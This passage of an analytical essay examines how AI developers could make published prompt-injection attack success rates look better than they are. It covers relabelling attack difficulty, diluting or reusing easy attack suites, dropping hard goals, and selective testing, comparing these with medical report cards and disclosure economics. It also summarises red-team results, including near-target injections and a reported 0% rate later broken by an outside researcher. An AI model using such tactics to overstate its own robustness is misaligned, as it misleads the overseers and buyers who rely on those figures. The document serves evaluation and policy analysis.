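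Hannan and colleagues offer some reassurance by reporting that actual and predicted deaths matched closely at ten levels of patient risk. The match shows that the model described the recorded data well, but the example limits what else it can prove. A model fitted to loosely recorded data can match them just as closely, because its predictions reflect whatever the labels mean on average.

### Diagnoses that take people out of the figure

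Some codes remove a patient from the published figure, which benefits a surgeon more than a higher expected rate does. In theory, a New York or Massachusetts surgeon who expected a bypass patient to do badly could also close a small hole in the heart during the operation. This adds little risk, but it would change the operation from "bypass alone" to "bypass plus another procedure", which the report card didn't cover. Massachusetts prevented this by deciding in advance that such operations still counted as bypass alone.

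Since 2012, Medicare has published the share of each American nursing home's long-stay residents who take antipsychotic drugs. These drugs increase the risk of death in elderly people with dementia, and some homes have used them to sedate residents who are hard to look after. The measure leaves out people with schizophrenia, because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for it, so a schizophrenia diagnosis removes a resident from the home's published rate.

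Suppose a home has 100 residents, of whom 20 take antipsychotics, and two of those 20 have schizophrenia. Its published rate is 18 out of 98, or 18%. If a doctor diagnoses schizophrenia in eight more of the residents who take the drugs, the rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, even though no one's medication has changed.

The inspector general of the US health department found in *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs in Nursing Homes* (2021) that nearly a third of the residents whom nursing homes had reported as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claim for it in 2018. The office's later report, *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022), found that unsupported reports of schizophrenia nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019, many of them in a small number of homes. A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, since the doctor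 might not have billed for it. But schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, so it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many undocumented cases to appear among the very old.

This is stronger evidence of manipulation than New York's because the home's own report can be compared with an independent record. The suspicious cases are also concentrated, whereas they would be spread evenly if record-keeping had improved everywhere.

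English hospitals had a milder version of the problem with palliative care, which aims to keep dying patients comfortable. One widely published mortality ratio allowed for more deaths among patients with a palliative-care code, so a hospital that used the code freely would look safer. The official indicator that England introduced in 2011 does not adjust for palliative care. This removes the incentive to overuse the code, but it makes hospitals that care for many dying patients look worse than they should.

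### Was it publication or payment?

Medicare pays hospitals more for patients with more serious diagnoses, and hospitals became readier to record such diagnoses after this policy began in the 1980s. When recorded illness rises after report cards begin, the cause could therefore be payment rather than publication.

Payment is unlikely to directly explain New York's bypass figures, because the state collected the risk factors in a separate database that wasn't used to set bills. Doctors who wrote fuller notes for billing could still have raised the recorded risk as a side effect. The nursing-home case also suggests publication as the explanation, since Medicare did not base its payments on the antipsychotic measure. The measure did count towards the homes' public star ratings from 2015, and a home with few stars may lose customers.

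Since 2012, Medicare's readmissions programme has cut payments to hospitals whose patients come back within 30 days more often than expected. Medicare also publishes the rates. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell, and many people credited the programme. But Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) noticed that, at around the same time, a new electronic format had allowed hospitals to list more diagnoses on each claim (*Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*). This made patients look sicker, which raised the expected number of readmissions. Accounting for the new format reduced the apparent improvement in the targeted conditions by 48%.

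A change to a form produced about half of the apparent improvement in care without anyone needing to cheat. This suggests that people should be careful about inferring bad intentions from a rise in recorded risk alone.

Insurance arrangements can distort comparisons even without a published league table. Schaffer, Mack and DiMaio (2025) studied 1,158,701 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery between 2008 and 2019, comparing those in traditional Medicare with those in privately run Medicare Advantage plans. Differences in how the two groups' illnesses were recorded could bias a comparison of their survival, even after risk adjustment.

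Payment and publication would be harder to separate for AI developers than in medicine. No insurer pays developers according to the difficulty of their tests, but a developer could win large contracts by publishing a low attack success rate.

### What an adjusted attack success rate would look like

No developer appears to publish an attack success rate adjusted for attack difficulty. The fear that developers would overstate difficulty is therefore based on an analogy with medicine rather than on any known case.

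If publication became compulsory, developers would still have a fair argument for adjusting results for attack difficulty. A developer that hired skilled attackers would report a higher attack success rate than one that copied old injections from the internet, much as a hospital that accepts frail patients has more deaths. This unfairness arises only because each developer would choose its own attacks, so there would be little to adjust if every agent faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

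Evaluators already grade attacks by effort under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. They consider how long an attack takes and how much expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The result describes how strong an attacker the product can resist. To adjust an attack success rate for difficulty, a regulator would also need to know what rate to expect at each level.

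Suppose a regulator had established that, across many agents, simple injections succeed 2% of the time, skilled ones 10% and expert ones 30%, and that 10% succeed overall. A developer attacks its own agent 1,000 times, and 96 attempts succeed.

| | Simple attempts | Skilled attempts | Expert attempts | Expected successes | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80 | 12.0% |
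| 150 skilled attempts relabelled as expert | 500 | 250 | 250 | 110 | 8.7% |

The raw rate is 9.6% in both rows. Only the labels are different, yet the agent has moved from worse than average to better than average, as the surgeon did when expected deaths rose from five to seven.

Such labels would often be debatable. A developer could truthfully label the injections in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 as expert attacks, because experts wrote them and revised them until they worked. It could just as truthfully label them as fixed attacks of moderate difficulty, because nobody had adapted them to Opus 4.8. With the weights above, the first label would give three times as many expected successes as the second.

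The main candidates for adjustment differ in how easily a developer could stretch them.

| Adjustment | What the developer could overstate | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort and skill | Hours spent, or the attackers' credentials | Work logs, and ideally the attackers themselves |
| Attacker's access | How much the attacker knew about the agent's instructions and safeguards | The briefing that attackers received |
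| Difficulty of the malicious task | How many steps it needs, or how suspicious it looks | The scenarios, to run on other agents |
| Agent's permissions | How much the agent has to be able to do | The product itself |

Effort is probably the easiest measure to inflate. A tester could count a week of meetings as part of the attack, or describe a junior contractor as an experienced security researcher. The number of attempts would be more reliable because software can log it. However, a thousand nearly identical attempts may take an attacker less thought than ten good ones.

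Another objection is that a regulator perhaps shouldn't adjust for permissions at all. Broad permissions make an agent a bigger target, but the developer chose them, whereas a surgeon didn't choose the patient's diabetes. Giving the developer credit for them would be like giving a surgeon credit for shock that the operation caused. The same goes for weak safeguards. A reasonable rule would be to adjust for the attacker's circumstances but not for the developer's design decisions.

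Pennsylvania's rule about shock also suggests recording attack difficulty before the test. If a developer assigned the labels after seeing the results, it could label the successful attacks as hard, even in good faith, because an attack that beats your product looks clever. Labeling attacks before the test would prevent this, unless the developer had already run them privately and knew which ones worked.

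The closest existing adjustment comes from jailbreak testing. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how often a model gives unsafe answers to plain harmful requests, then disguises the same requests with known jailbreaks and measures again. It calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 264 harmful requests. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points.

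Subtracting a baseline is fair if the aim is to measure what the jailbreak adds, but a model with a poor baseline can look resilient. If model A gives unsafe answers 2% of the time normally and 12% under attack, its gap is 10 points. If model B goes from 15% to 20%, its gap is 5 points, although it gives more unsafe answers in both conditions. Maple and colleagues warn that a model with weaker ordinary safety can degrade less under attack, and advise reading the safety and resilience scores together, alongside the model's capabilities. Three of the larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may have been robust, but they may also have misunderstood the disguised requests or refused anything that resembled a jailbreak.

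The method wouldn't transfer well to prompt injection. An agent that reads an ordinary invoice almost never forwards a login code to a stranger, so the baseline would be close to zero and subtracting it would change little. The benchmark doesn't cover agents, and it doesn't give models credit for facing harder jailbreaks. MLCommons chooses the requests and the attacks itself, so a developer can't relabel them.

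A regulator could measure attack difficulty instead of relying on what developers declare. It would run each developer's attacks on a panel of reference agents and use the share that succeeded as the expected rate. A developer might call an old white-text injection an expert attack, but if it failed on every agent in the panel, the expected rate would be close to zero and the developer would gain nothing from the label.

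But a panel of reference agents can go out of date, much like a risk model fitted to old records. If the agents were two years old, a developer could pick attacks that succeed 40% of the time against them but only 4% against recent agents. Its agent would appear ten times better than expected, and so would every rival's. A panel of current agents would fix this if the regulator replaced them every few months and developers let their newest agents serve as the standard for competitors.

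## Easier attack suites: when the tested party chooses the test

Relabelling an attack helps a developer only if someone adjusts the success rate for difficulty. Without that adjustment, a developer can lower the rate more simply by testing with attacks that rarely work. Surgeons can't design their patients as developers can design attacks, so the closest case in health care is an American payment scheme that lets doctors choose which quality measures count towards their score.

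### Doctors who choose their own measures

Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which started in 2017, scores each participating doctor or practice out of 100 and uses the score to raise or lower their Medicare payments two years later. In the first year, 60% of the score came from quality measures, and doctors chose six of these from a list of about 300. They were given a choice because a skin specialist and a heart surgeon do such different work that few measures would suit both. Similarly, an attack written for a coding agent may make no sense against one that only reads email.

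The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission's *Moving beyond the Merit-based Incentive Payment System* (2018) gives the fullest criticism of the scheme and advised Congress to abolish it. One of its main objections was that nobody could compare two doctors' scores, because each score combined a different set of measures. Many of the measures also revealed little. Of the 403 options available to doctors, counting each way of reporting a measure separately, 113 were "topped out", meaning that most doctors scored near the maximum, and another 145 had no benchmark. Medicare was reluctant to remove the topped-out measures because every doctor needed six measures to report.

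Doctors could also report more than six measures, and Medicare would count the best six. This could raise a score considerably without any change in care. If a doctor's points on each measure were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, reporting six measures would give an average of 5 points, while reporting twelve and keeping the best six would give about 7.3. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a doctor who does well on one measure tends to do well on others.

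A developer could gain more from the same trick because it needs only one good figure. If it ran twelve attack suites whose success rates fell at random between 0% and 20%, the average rate would be about 10%, but the lowest would typically be about 1.5%.

### Did doctors choose the measures that flattered them?

Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, tested this using two schemes that came before MIPS. From 2014, practices with at least 100 clinicians had to publish the results of a patient survey, but they could choose whether the results also counted towards their pay. The researchers could therefore see the scores of practices that had chosen not to count them, whereas they could not see the results of an attack suite that a developer ran and kept to itself.

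The researchers ranked 301 practices by their first survey results. In the first year, 78.9% of the best fifth chose to count the results towards their pay, compared with 65.9% of the worst fifth. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, which makes sense because practices chose before they knew their scores. Two years later the shares were 96.3% and 67.9%.

The timing suggests that practices learned how they were doing and then chose which measures to count. However, the researchers could follow only 140 of the practices for two years, so the true gap could be anywhere from 9 to 47 percentage points. About two-thirds of the worst practices also kept counting results that had been poor. Roberts and colleagues point out that pay depended on many measures, so a practice couldn't be sure what it would gain by leaving one out. A developer would have no such doubt, because it could run a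 suite privately and see the rate before deciding whether to publish it.

### How well the scores reflected care

*Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of about 38,000 surgeons, anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors from the system's first year with results at their hospitals. Half of the quality scores were 92 or higher, which left little room to tell good doctors from excellent ones. It found no link between the scores and hospitals' overall rates of serious complications after surgery.

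Heart surgeons' scores were more informative. Where those scores were in the lowest tenth, the death rate after bypass surgery was 0.41 percentage points higher than where they were in the top half. The researchers tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would have appeared by chance. But readmissions after bypass surgery followed the same pattern, so chance is a less likely explanation for this link.

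Self-chosen measures may not be the main reason for the weak links elsewhere. Most measures recorded what a doctor did rather than how the patient fared, and a hospital's complications depend on many people besides the surgeon. But Bond, Schpero and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Individual Primary Care Physician Merit-based Incentive Payment System Score*, found that primary care doctors' scores in 2019 were also inconsistently related to the quality of their care. Among low-scoring doctors, those with good patient outcomes had sicker and more socially vulnerable patients than those with poor outcomes. Medicare had been giving extra points to doctors with many such patients since 2018, according to *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, but evidently not enough to prevent this pattern.

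### Was it the money?

In the study by Roberts and colleagues, practices had to publish their survey results whichever measures they chose. Their choice affected only their pay, so the study shows that some practices selected measures for money. It can't show that they would have done so for their reputation.

MIPS doesn't separate the two motives either. MedPAC noted that Medicare's public website had very little quality information about individual doctors, so a flattering score did little for a doctor's reputation. But the commission calculated that if the typical score were 90, a doctor with 100 might eventually receive up to 22% more in Medicare payments, including a bonus for exceptional performance. In the first year, though, Medicare expected only 5% of participants to lose any money.

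Customers would reward a developer for a low attack success rate, and that reward might be much bigger or much smaller than a doctor's bonus. MIPS and its predecessors are therefore good evidence that some people choose flattering measures when they are paid for good results, but weak evidence about what happens when results are only published.

Doctors' choice of measures has also proved hard to abolish. On 4 November 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced that the original form of MIPS would end after the 2030 performance period, more than 12 years after the commission's advice. Its replacement gives doctors shorter lists of measures, each for a particular specialty or condition. According to MDinteractive, a company that helps practices report their results, doctors using these lists must report four measures. From 2027 one of the four must be a designated "core" measure, but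 doctors will still choose the other three.

### From 11% to 81%

A developer could report a much lower attack success rate by choosing which attacks to use. In CAISI's January 2025 experiment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The old attacks weren't obviously weak. The model resisted them much better than its predecessor had, so a developer that tested only with them could have honestly reported an improvement.

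The new attacks, which the team developed in AgentDojo's simulated office, also worked in its simulated bank, travel agency and Slack workspace.

A developer wouldn't have to leave out the new attacks to get a low figure. It could dilute them instead. If a share s of the attempts uses the new attack and the rest use the old one, then

**reported rate = (1 − s) × 11% + s × 81%**

| Share of attempts using the new attack | Reported attack success rate, by attempt |
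|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 46% |
| All | 81% |

With the 10% mixture, the developer could truthfully say that its suite included attacks designed for this model and report a rate of 18%. Readers couldn't tell that one of the attacks worked four times out of five unless the developer published a rate for each attack.

Dilution works because an average gives every attempt the same weight, whereas a real attacker who found the better attack would stop using the other one. If testers instead tried every attack in every scenario and counted a scenario as broken when any attack worked, adding old attacks could never lower the rate. The rate would be at least 81% for every suite that contained the new attack.

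A current agent might show a much smaller gap or a larger one, but the arithmetic of dilution would be the same.

### What "adaptive" can mean

Published defences have had the same trouble as CAISI's model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues retested jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had looked strong in earlier tests, this time adapting the attacks to each defence. Most of the defences failed. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set may detect only those attacks, and an attacker who can watch how it responds will look for one it misses.

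A rate measured with fixed attacks is therefore better read as a minimum, because an attacker who adapts may succeed far more often.

Requiring developers to use adaptive attacks wouldn't stop them from choosing an easy test, because adaptive attacks vary a great deal in strength. When Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on agents in AgentDojo, one method succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and another only 24.1%. The better method's success also depended on which language model wrote the attacks. More capable models wrote more effective ones, while some models with strong safety training refused to write them. A developer could choose a model that writes weak attacks or refuses to write them, and still call its test adaptive.

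The tested party could also adapt the attacks to a model other than the one being tested. In the same study, attacks developed against small open models worked on new tasks but didn't carry over to GPT-5. A suite built this way would sound sophisticated and produce a success rate close to zero. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8, which used attacks developed against Opus 4.7, was a much milder case.

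A low attack success rate can also be genuine. Even when the automated attacker worked directly against GPT-5, only about 5% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5 may have been hard to hijack, or the attacker may have been weak, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Having skilled human attackers test the same agent would help settle it.

Fixed attacks take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat them exactly, which makes them useful for checking whether a new version has become worse. The result of an adaptive test depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so a change in the rate from one year to the next might only mean that different people ran the attacks. A developer that publishes a fixed-attack rate isn't necessarily hiding anything, as long as it says that the attacks were fixed.

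### Changing what the attacker wants

Every attack also has a goal, and the choice of goals can change the rate as much as the choice of wording. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. If one of the five had a 90% success rate, a developer could lower the average to about 49% by dropping that task.

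Dropping a task might remove the most dangerous result or the least dangerous one. One task that often succeeded was downloading and running a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do great harm. An average across goals gives both the same weight as the harmless email.

Most injection tests give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's request. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models were learning to reject such obvious diversions while remaining vulnerable to smaller changes. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attacker might try to make the assistant print something else entirely, or write the announcement with a start time of 11 a.m. The second attack, which the paper calls near-target,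 would produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

They built near-target attacks for existing test tasks and ran them on seven models. One group of attacks was meant to cause incorrect results and another to cause harmful ones, such as disclosing a private phone number. Every model faced the same attacks, none of which adapted to the model under test. Here are the results for three of the models on AgentDojo, without added safeguards.

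| AgentDojo, share of single attempts that succeeded | Unrelated goal | Near-target, incorrect result | Near-target, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 17 times higher in the second column than in the first. Gemini 3.7 Flash is ahead of Claude Opus 5 when the goal is unrelated, but Claude is ahead when it is near-target. This reversal is fragile because Claude's 0.7% probably represents a single successful attack. With three attempts instead of one, the two models tie at 1.5% on unrelated goals.

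The scoring rule changed between the columns along with the goal. For unrelated goals, the researchers scored success with AgentDojo's own checks of the simulated workplace. For near-target goals that required an action, they counted a success as soon as the agent issued the right command, whether or not the command took effect. This looser rule could account for part of the 17-fold difference.

The same study includes a cleaner comparison, in which one language model judged whether both kinds of attack had succeeded in nearly 1,400 tasks, such as answering questions about a document. It agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. With three attempts per task, attackers with goals unrelated to the task succeeded in 0.4% of tasks against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% against Claude Opus 5. When the attackers wanted an incorrect answer instead, the rates were 33.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.2%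 for Claude Opus 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks six times harder to attack on one suite and clearly easier on the other. These tasks didn't involve taking actions, and the models ran with different amounts of reasoning, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the two products. But each model kept its own settings throughout, so the settings alone can't explain why the order reversed.

The near-target rates are not always the ones that matter, because some of the incorrect results were minor, such as scheduling a regular payment for the wrong day. When the count was limited to harmful results, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo rose only from 0.8% to 2.1%. A developer could reasonably leave these attacks out of its suite on the grounds that a late payment matters less than a stolen password. Another developer could give the same explanation but leave them out because they would multiply its published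 rate.

### Scores against known attacks

OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 3.7% succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 0.2% against GPT-5.4.

If OpenAI used the same test both times, the known attacks were useful because they revealed a possible decline. But they can't show how GPT-5.5 would fare against an attacker who studied it first. That attacker's success rate might be near 3.7% or many times higher. A careful reader can infer this limitation from the description "known attacks", but the bare mandate would let a developer publish the number without the description.

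A result of zero is even easier to misread. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned. The test recorded an attack success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios with ten runs each. An outside researcher later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample of attempts.

Bad luck in the choice of those 72 scenarios can't plausibly explain the difference. If they were a random sample of the attacks Claude Code might face, zero successes would mean, with 95% confidence, that attackers could break no more than about 4% of such scenarios. The researcher's attack must have been of a kind that the suite didn't represent. Adding more scenarios like the existing ones wouldn't have revealed it, but would have made the result of zero look stronger.

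Anthropic and the firm it hired didn't necessarily pick easy attacks, since someone who designs an attack after reading about a product's defences has an advantage over someone who wrote a list beforehand. Similarly, human testers found weaknesses in dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, even though OpenAI's automated attacker had failed every time. The outside result for Claude Code also has a selection problem, because researchers tend to publish the attacks that work. A rate of 60% to 80% for one successful attack isn't an estimate of how often attackers in general would succeed.

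### Suites that have become easy

A developer can end up with an easy suite without meaning to. Public attacks circulate for years, and developers train their models to resist them, so a suite that was hard when it was new may be easy by the time a developer publishes results from it.

Training an agent against known attacks helps users when it also protects them from new ones. If the agent learns to resist only the attacks in the suite, or ones very like them, the published attack success rate is misleading. The rate looks the same in both cases, as in these invented results for three agents.

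| | Last year's agents, known suite | New agent, known suite | New agent, fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suite was always easy | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| The new agent learned to resist this suite | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| The new agent is more secure in general | 30% | 2% | 3% |

All three developers would publish 2%. Running each suite on last year's agents identifies the developer whose attacks never worked. Telling the other two apart requires fresh attacks that their agents weren't trained on. The comparison is only fair if the fresh attacks are about as hard to resist as the old ones were when they were new, which may be difficult for testers to judge.

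Gong and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained by its developers specifically to resist prompt injection. In the document tasks, attackers with unrelated goals succeeded against it 3.2% of the time when they had three attempts. Attackers who wanted an incorrect answer succeeded 36.7% of the time. One would expect this gap if the training had taught the model to detect obvious detours but not subtle ones.

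This isn't proof, because GPT-5.6 Sol showed an even steeper rise and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which attacks were used in its training. Near-target attacks may be harder for any model to resist. A better test would compare two copies of the same model, only one of which was trained on the known attacks, using attacks that were new to both.

Medicare's topped-out measures, on which most doctors score near the maximum, are similarly hard to interpret. Scores may be high because these doctors have all adopted good practice, in which case the measure has worked, or because doctors who would score badly chose to report something else. MedPAC objected that doctors could keep choosing these measures for years while Medicare slowly retired them.

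Heart surgery report cards are less exposed to this problem because a surgeon operates on different patients each year. A surgeon who gets better at bypass operations is likely to do better with the next patient too. But an attack suite can contain the same attacks every year, so a developer can practise on them.

It is therefore hard to judge a developer's intent from an easy suite alone. The most suspicious pattern would be a developer publishing results from a test after leaving out attacks it knew worked on its agent. A developer that keeps using an old suite to allow comparison with earlier models has a better excuse, at least until the attack success rate gets so close to zero that there is little left to compare.

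Under a mandate, the easiest choice for a developer would be to reuse its old attack suite. Rerunning last year's test would produce a lower attack success rate almost every year, without anyone at the company having to decide to mislead people. A developer could also make its agent look better by writing weak attacks, but it would have to do so deliberately, and its own staff would know.

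## Would compulsion make selective testing worse than voluntary publication?

Developers can already choose easy attacks, test only their best product and keep bad results to themselves. A mandate would remove the option of publishing nothing. Its effect therefore depends on what developers who now publish nothing would do instead, and on whether careful developers could stay careful without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

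### What buyers can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that suggests a mandate might be unnecessary, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. Suppose five developers have run the same injection test and know that their agents have attack success rates of 2%, 6%, 12%, 20% and 40%. If none of them publishes, buyers assume that every agent has the average rate, 16%. The three developers with lower rates gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the two remaining agents are the worst two, which average 30%, so the developer at 20% publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the last agent is the one at 40%, even if its developer says nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

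Unravelling often stops partway. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, note that sellers delay or bury bad news, or make their products hard to compare. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treats the failure of unravelling as one of its main questions.

The most relevant obstacle for injection testing is that a silent developer may not have run the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show why this protects sellers with bad results. Add to the example ten developers who have never tested and whose agents would also average 16%. If the developers at 20% and 40% keep quiet, buyers see twelve silent developers, and those developers' agents average 18.3%. The developer at 20% now looks slightly better by staying silent than by publishing, and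 the one at 40% looks much better.

Buyers of AI agents are in roughly this position, because few developers publish injection results and outsiders can't tell which of the others have tested. Unravelling also depends on each seller having only one figure to reveal or hide. A developer with a bad result on a hard test can avoid silence by publishing a good result from an easy one.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

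A developer that must publish every result has less reason to run tests that might produce bad ones. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined this problem for tests that cost nothing. Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994) found that firms have more incentive to acquire information when they may keep it private. Polinsky and Shavell later added that the extra testing can make society better off even though firms hide bad results, because buyers learn of more good results.

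Suppose a developer's agent is equally likely to be strong, with an attack success rate of 10% on a hard test, or weak, with a rate of 30%, and the developer doesn't know which. The test costs $2 million, and the developer loses $1 million in profit for every percentage point of attack success that buyers expect.

If publication is voluntary, the developer will publish an attack success rate of 10% and hide one of 30%. Suppose a third of all developers can't afford the test and the rest run it. Half of those who run it get 30% and don't publish. Half of the unpublished agents are then untested, with an average rate of 20%, and the other half have a rate of 30%, so buyers expect 25% from any developer that doesn't publish. If developers must publish every result, only those that didn't test will have nothing published, and buyers will expect 20% from them.

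| Average profit lost | Doesn't test | Tests, including the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer may hide the result | $25 million | $19.5 million |
| Developer must publish the result | $20 million | $22 million |

The developer runs the test only if it can hide the result. The duty to publish discourages testing because a bad result does the developer more harm when it can't be hidden. Having no result also becomes less damaging, because buyers no longer suspect a silent developer of hiding something.

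The example gives developers less reason to test than Polinsky and Shavell's model does, in which testing keeps some value under a mandate because a firm can adjust its price to the result. It also leaves out that developers test agents mainly to repair them. If a $3 million repair before release could cut a weak agent's attack success rate from 30% to 15%, and only the final rate had to be published, testing would cost the developer $16 million on average, less than the $20 million it loses by not testing. A mandate covering only the released product would therefore discourage testing much less than one covering every experiment during development.

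Heavier penalties don't necessarily help. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) found that stricter enforcement reduces hiding but also reduces testing, including tests whose results the firm would have reported honestly. Suppose, in the original example without repairs, that inspectors discover half of all hidden results. If the fine is $1 million, the developer still tests and hides a bad result. If the fine is $12 million, the developer stops testing, because hiding is too risky and testing and publishing every result doesn't pay.

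According to Polinsky and Shavell, none of this matters if a firm must fully compensate customers for any harm, whoever was at fault. Customers then needn't care how risky the product is, so publication changes nothing. An AI developer that had to compensate customers for every login code stolen through its agent would want to know its true attack success rate even if no one else saw it.

### Three kinds of mandate

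The discouraging effect comes from a law that only requires developers to publish the results of whatever tests they run. A law could instead require every developer to test and publish, using either its own method or one set by the regulator.

Since 2007, after scandals over selective reporting, American law has required drug companies to post the results of many clinical trials. Dahm and colleagues quote campaigners who complained that the regulator could fine companies for not complying but rarely did. A drug company can't avoid the requirement by giving up testing, because it needs trials before it can sell a drug. An AI developer can sell an agent it has never tested for injection, so a duty to publish existing results would discourage testing more for AI agents than for drugs.

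Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a test. A developer may run automated attacks every day while it trains a model, and its staff may spend an afternoon trying to trick the agent without counting their attempts. This kind of mandate would give a developer a reason to keep its hardest testing informal, so that it had no success rate to report.

The bare mandate assumed so far prevents developers from staying silent, but it lets each one choose its own test method. California's SB 53 already takes this approach to catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises the law for requiring summaries of risk assessments without saying what an adequate assessment is or which tests it must include. Under a similar law on prompt injection, a developer could comply by running an old attack suite on its best-defended product.

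A developer might publish a pass/fail result instead of an attack success rate. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose the result, and concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Their sellers may withhold results, so the conclusion doesn't apply directly to a mandate. But if the law let developers choose the form of the result, "passed our injection test" would be an attractive way to comply, because buyers couldn't see how narrowly an agent had passed.

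A prescribed test method removes most of these choices, but developers can concentrate on whatever it measures. Polinsky and Shavell mention two narrow American testing rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Similarly, a prompt injection test that covered only email would miss an attack hidden in a shared folder.

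| Mandate | Easier attacks | Narrower scope | Favourable adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish whatever you tested | Avoid hard tests, or keep them informal | Leave weak products untested | Choose how to count and describe results |
| Test and publish by your own method | Choose a weak suite | Choose the best surface, unless the law lists them | Choose how to count and describe results |
| Test and publish by a set method | Train the agent on the set attacks | Neglect whatever the method omits | Little room, unless developers score their own tests |

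The own-method mandate also disadvantages developers who already publish results from hard tests. Suppose the law forced a rival of OpenAI that had published nothing to report its attack success rate, and it reported 1% on a set of old injections. GPT-6 Astra, at 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks, would look worse than an agent that might be much easier to hijack. OpenAI could explain the difference or switch to an easier test. Under voluntary publication, the rival would probably have kept its rate private, and OpenAI would not have faced the comparison.

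### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers have already tested privately and published selectively when a public ranking mattered to them, though no law required them to take part. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking members of the public to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers entered several unreleased versions of a model at once. Meta had 27 versions on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

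Testing many versions helps even if they are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a larger model were further apart, at 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

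LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It calculated that testing 50 versions would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as people voted on the released model. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who keeps the higher of two such scores benefits from this kind of error.

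Willison objected that the operators' first public reply had skipped the central issue, which was that the ranking encouraged gaming if companies could test dozens of models and quietly drop the low scores. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

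Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they couldn't see the private versions' final scores. Their evidence shows that developers had the opportunity to select and that some tested heavily, but not how much Meta or Google gained. Developers also had a good reason to test many versions, since finding and releasing the best model helps users, but publishing the luckiest score only misleads them.

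The Chatbot Arena case is closer to injection testing than anything in the hospital evidence. Injection figures would be more vulnerable to selective testing in one respect, because a lucky figure in a system card stays as it is unless someone repeats the test, whereas new votes gradually correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena.

### What publication cost New York's surgeons

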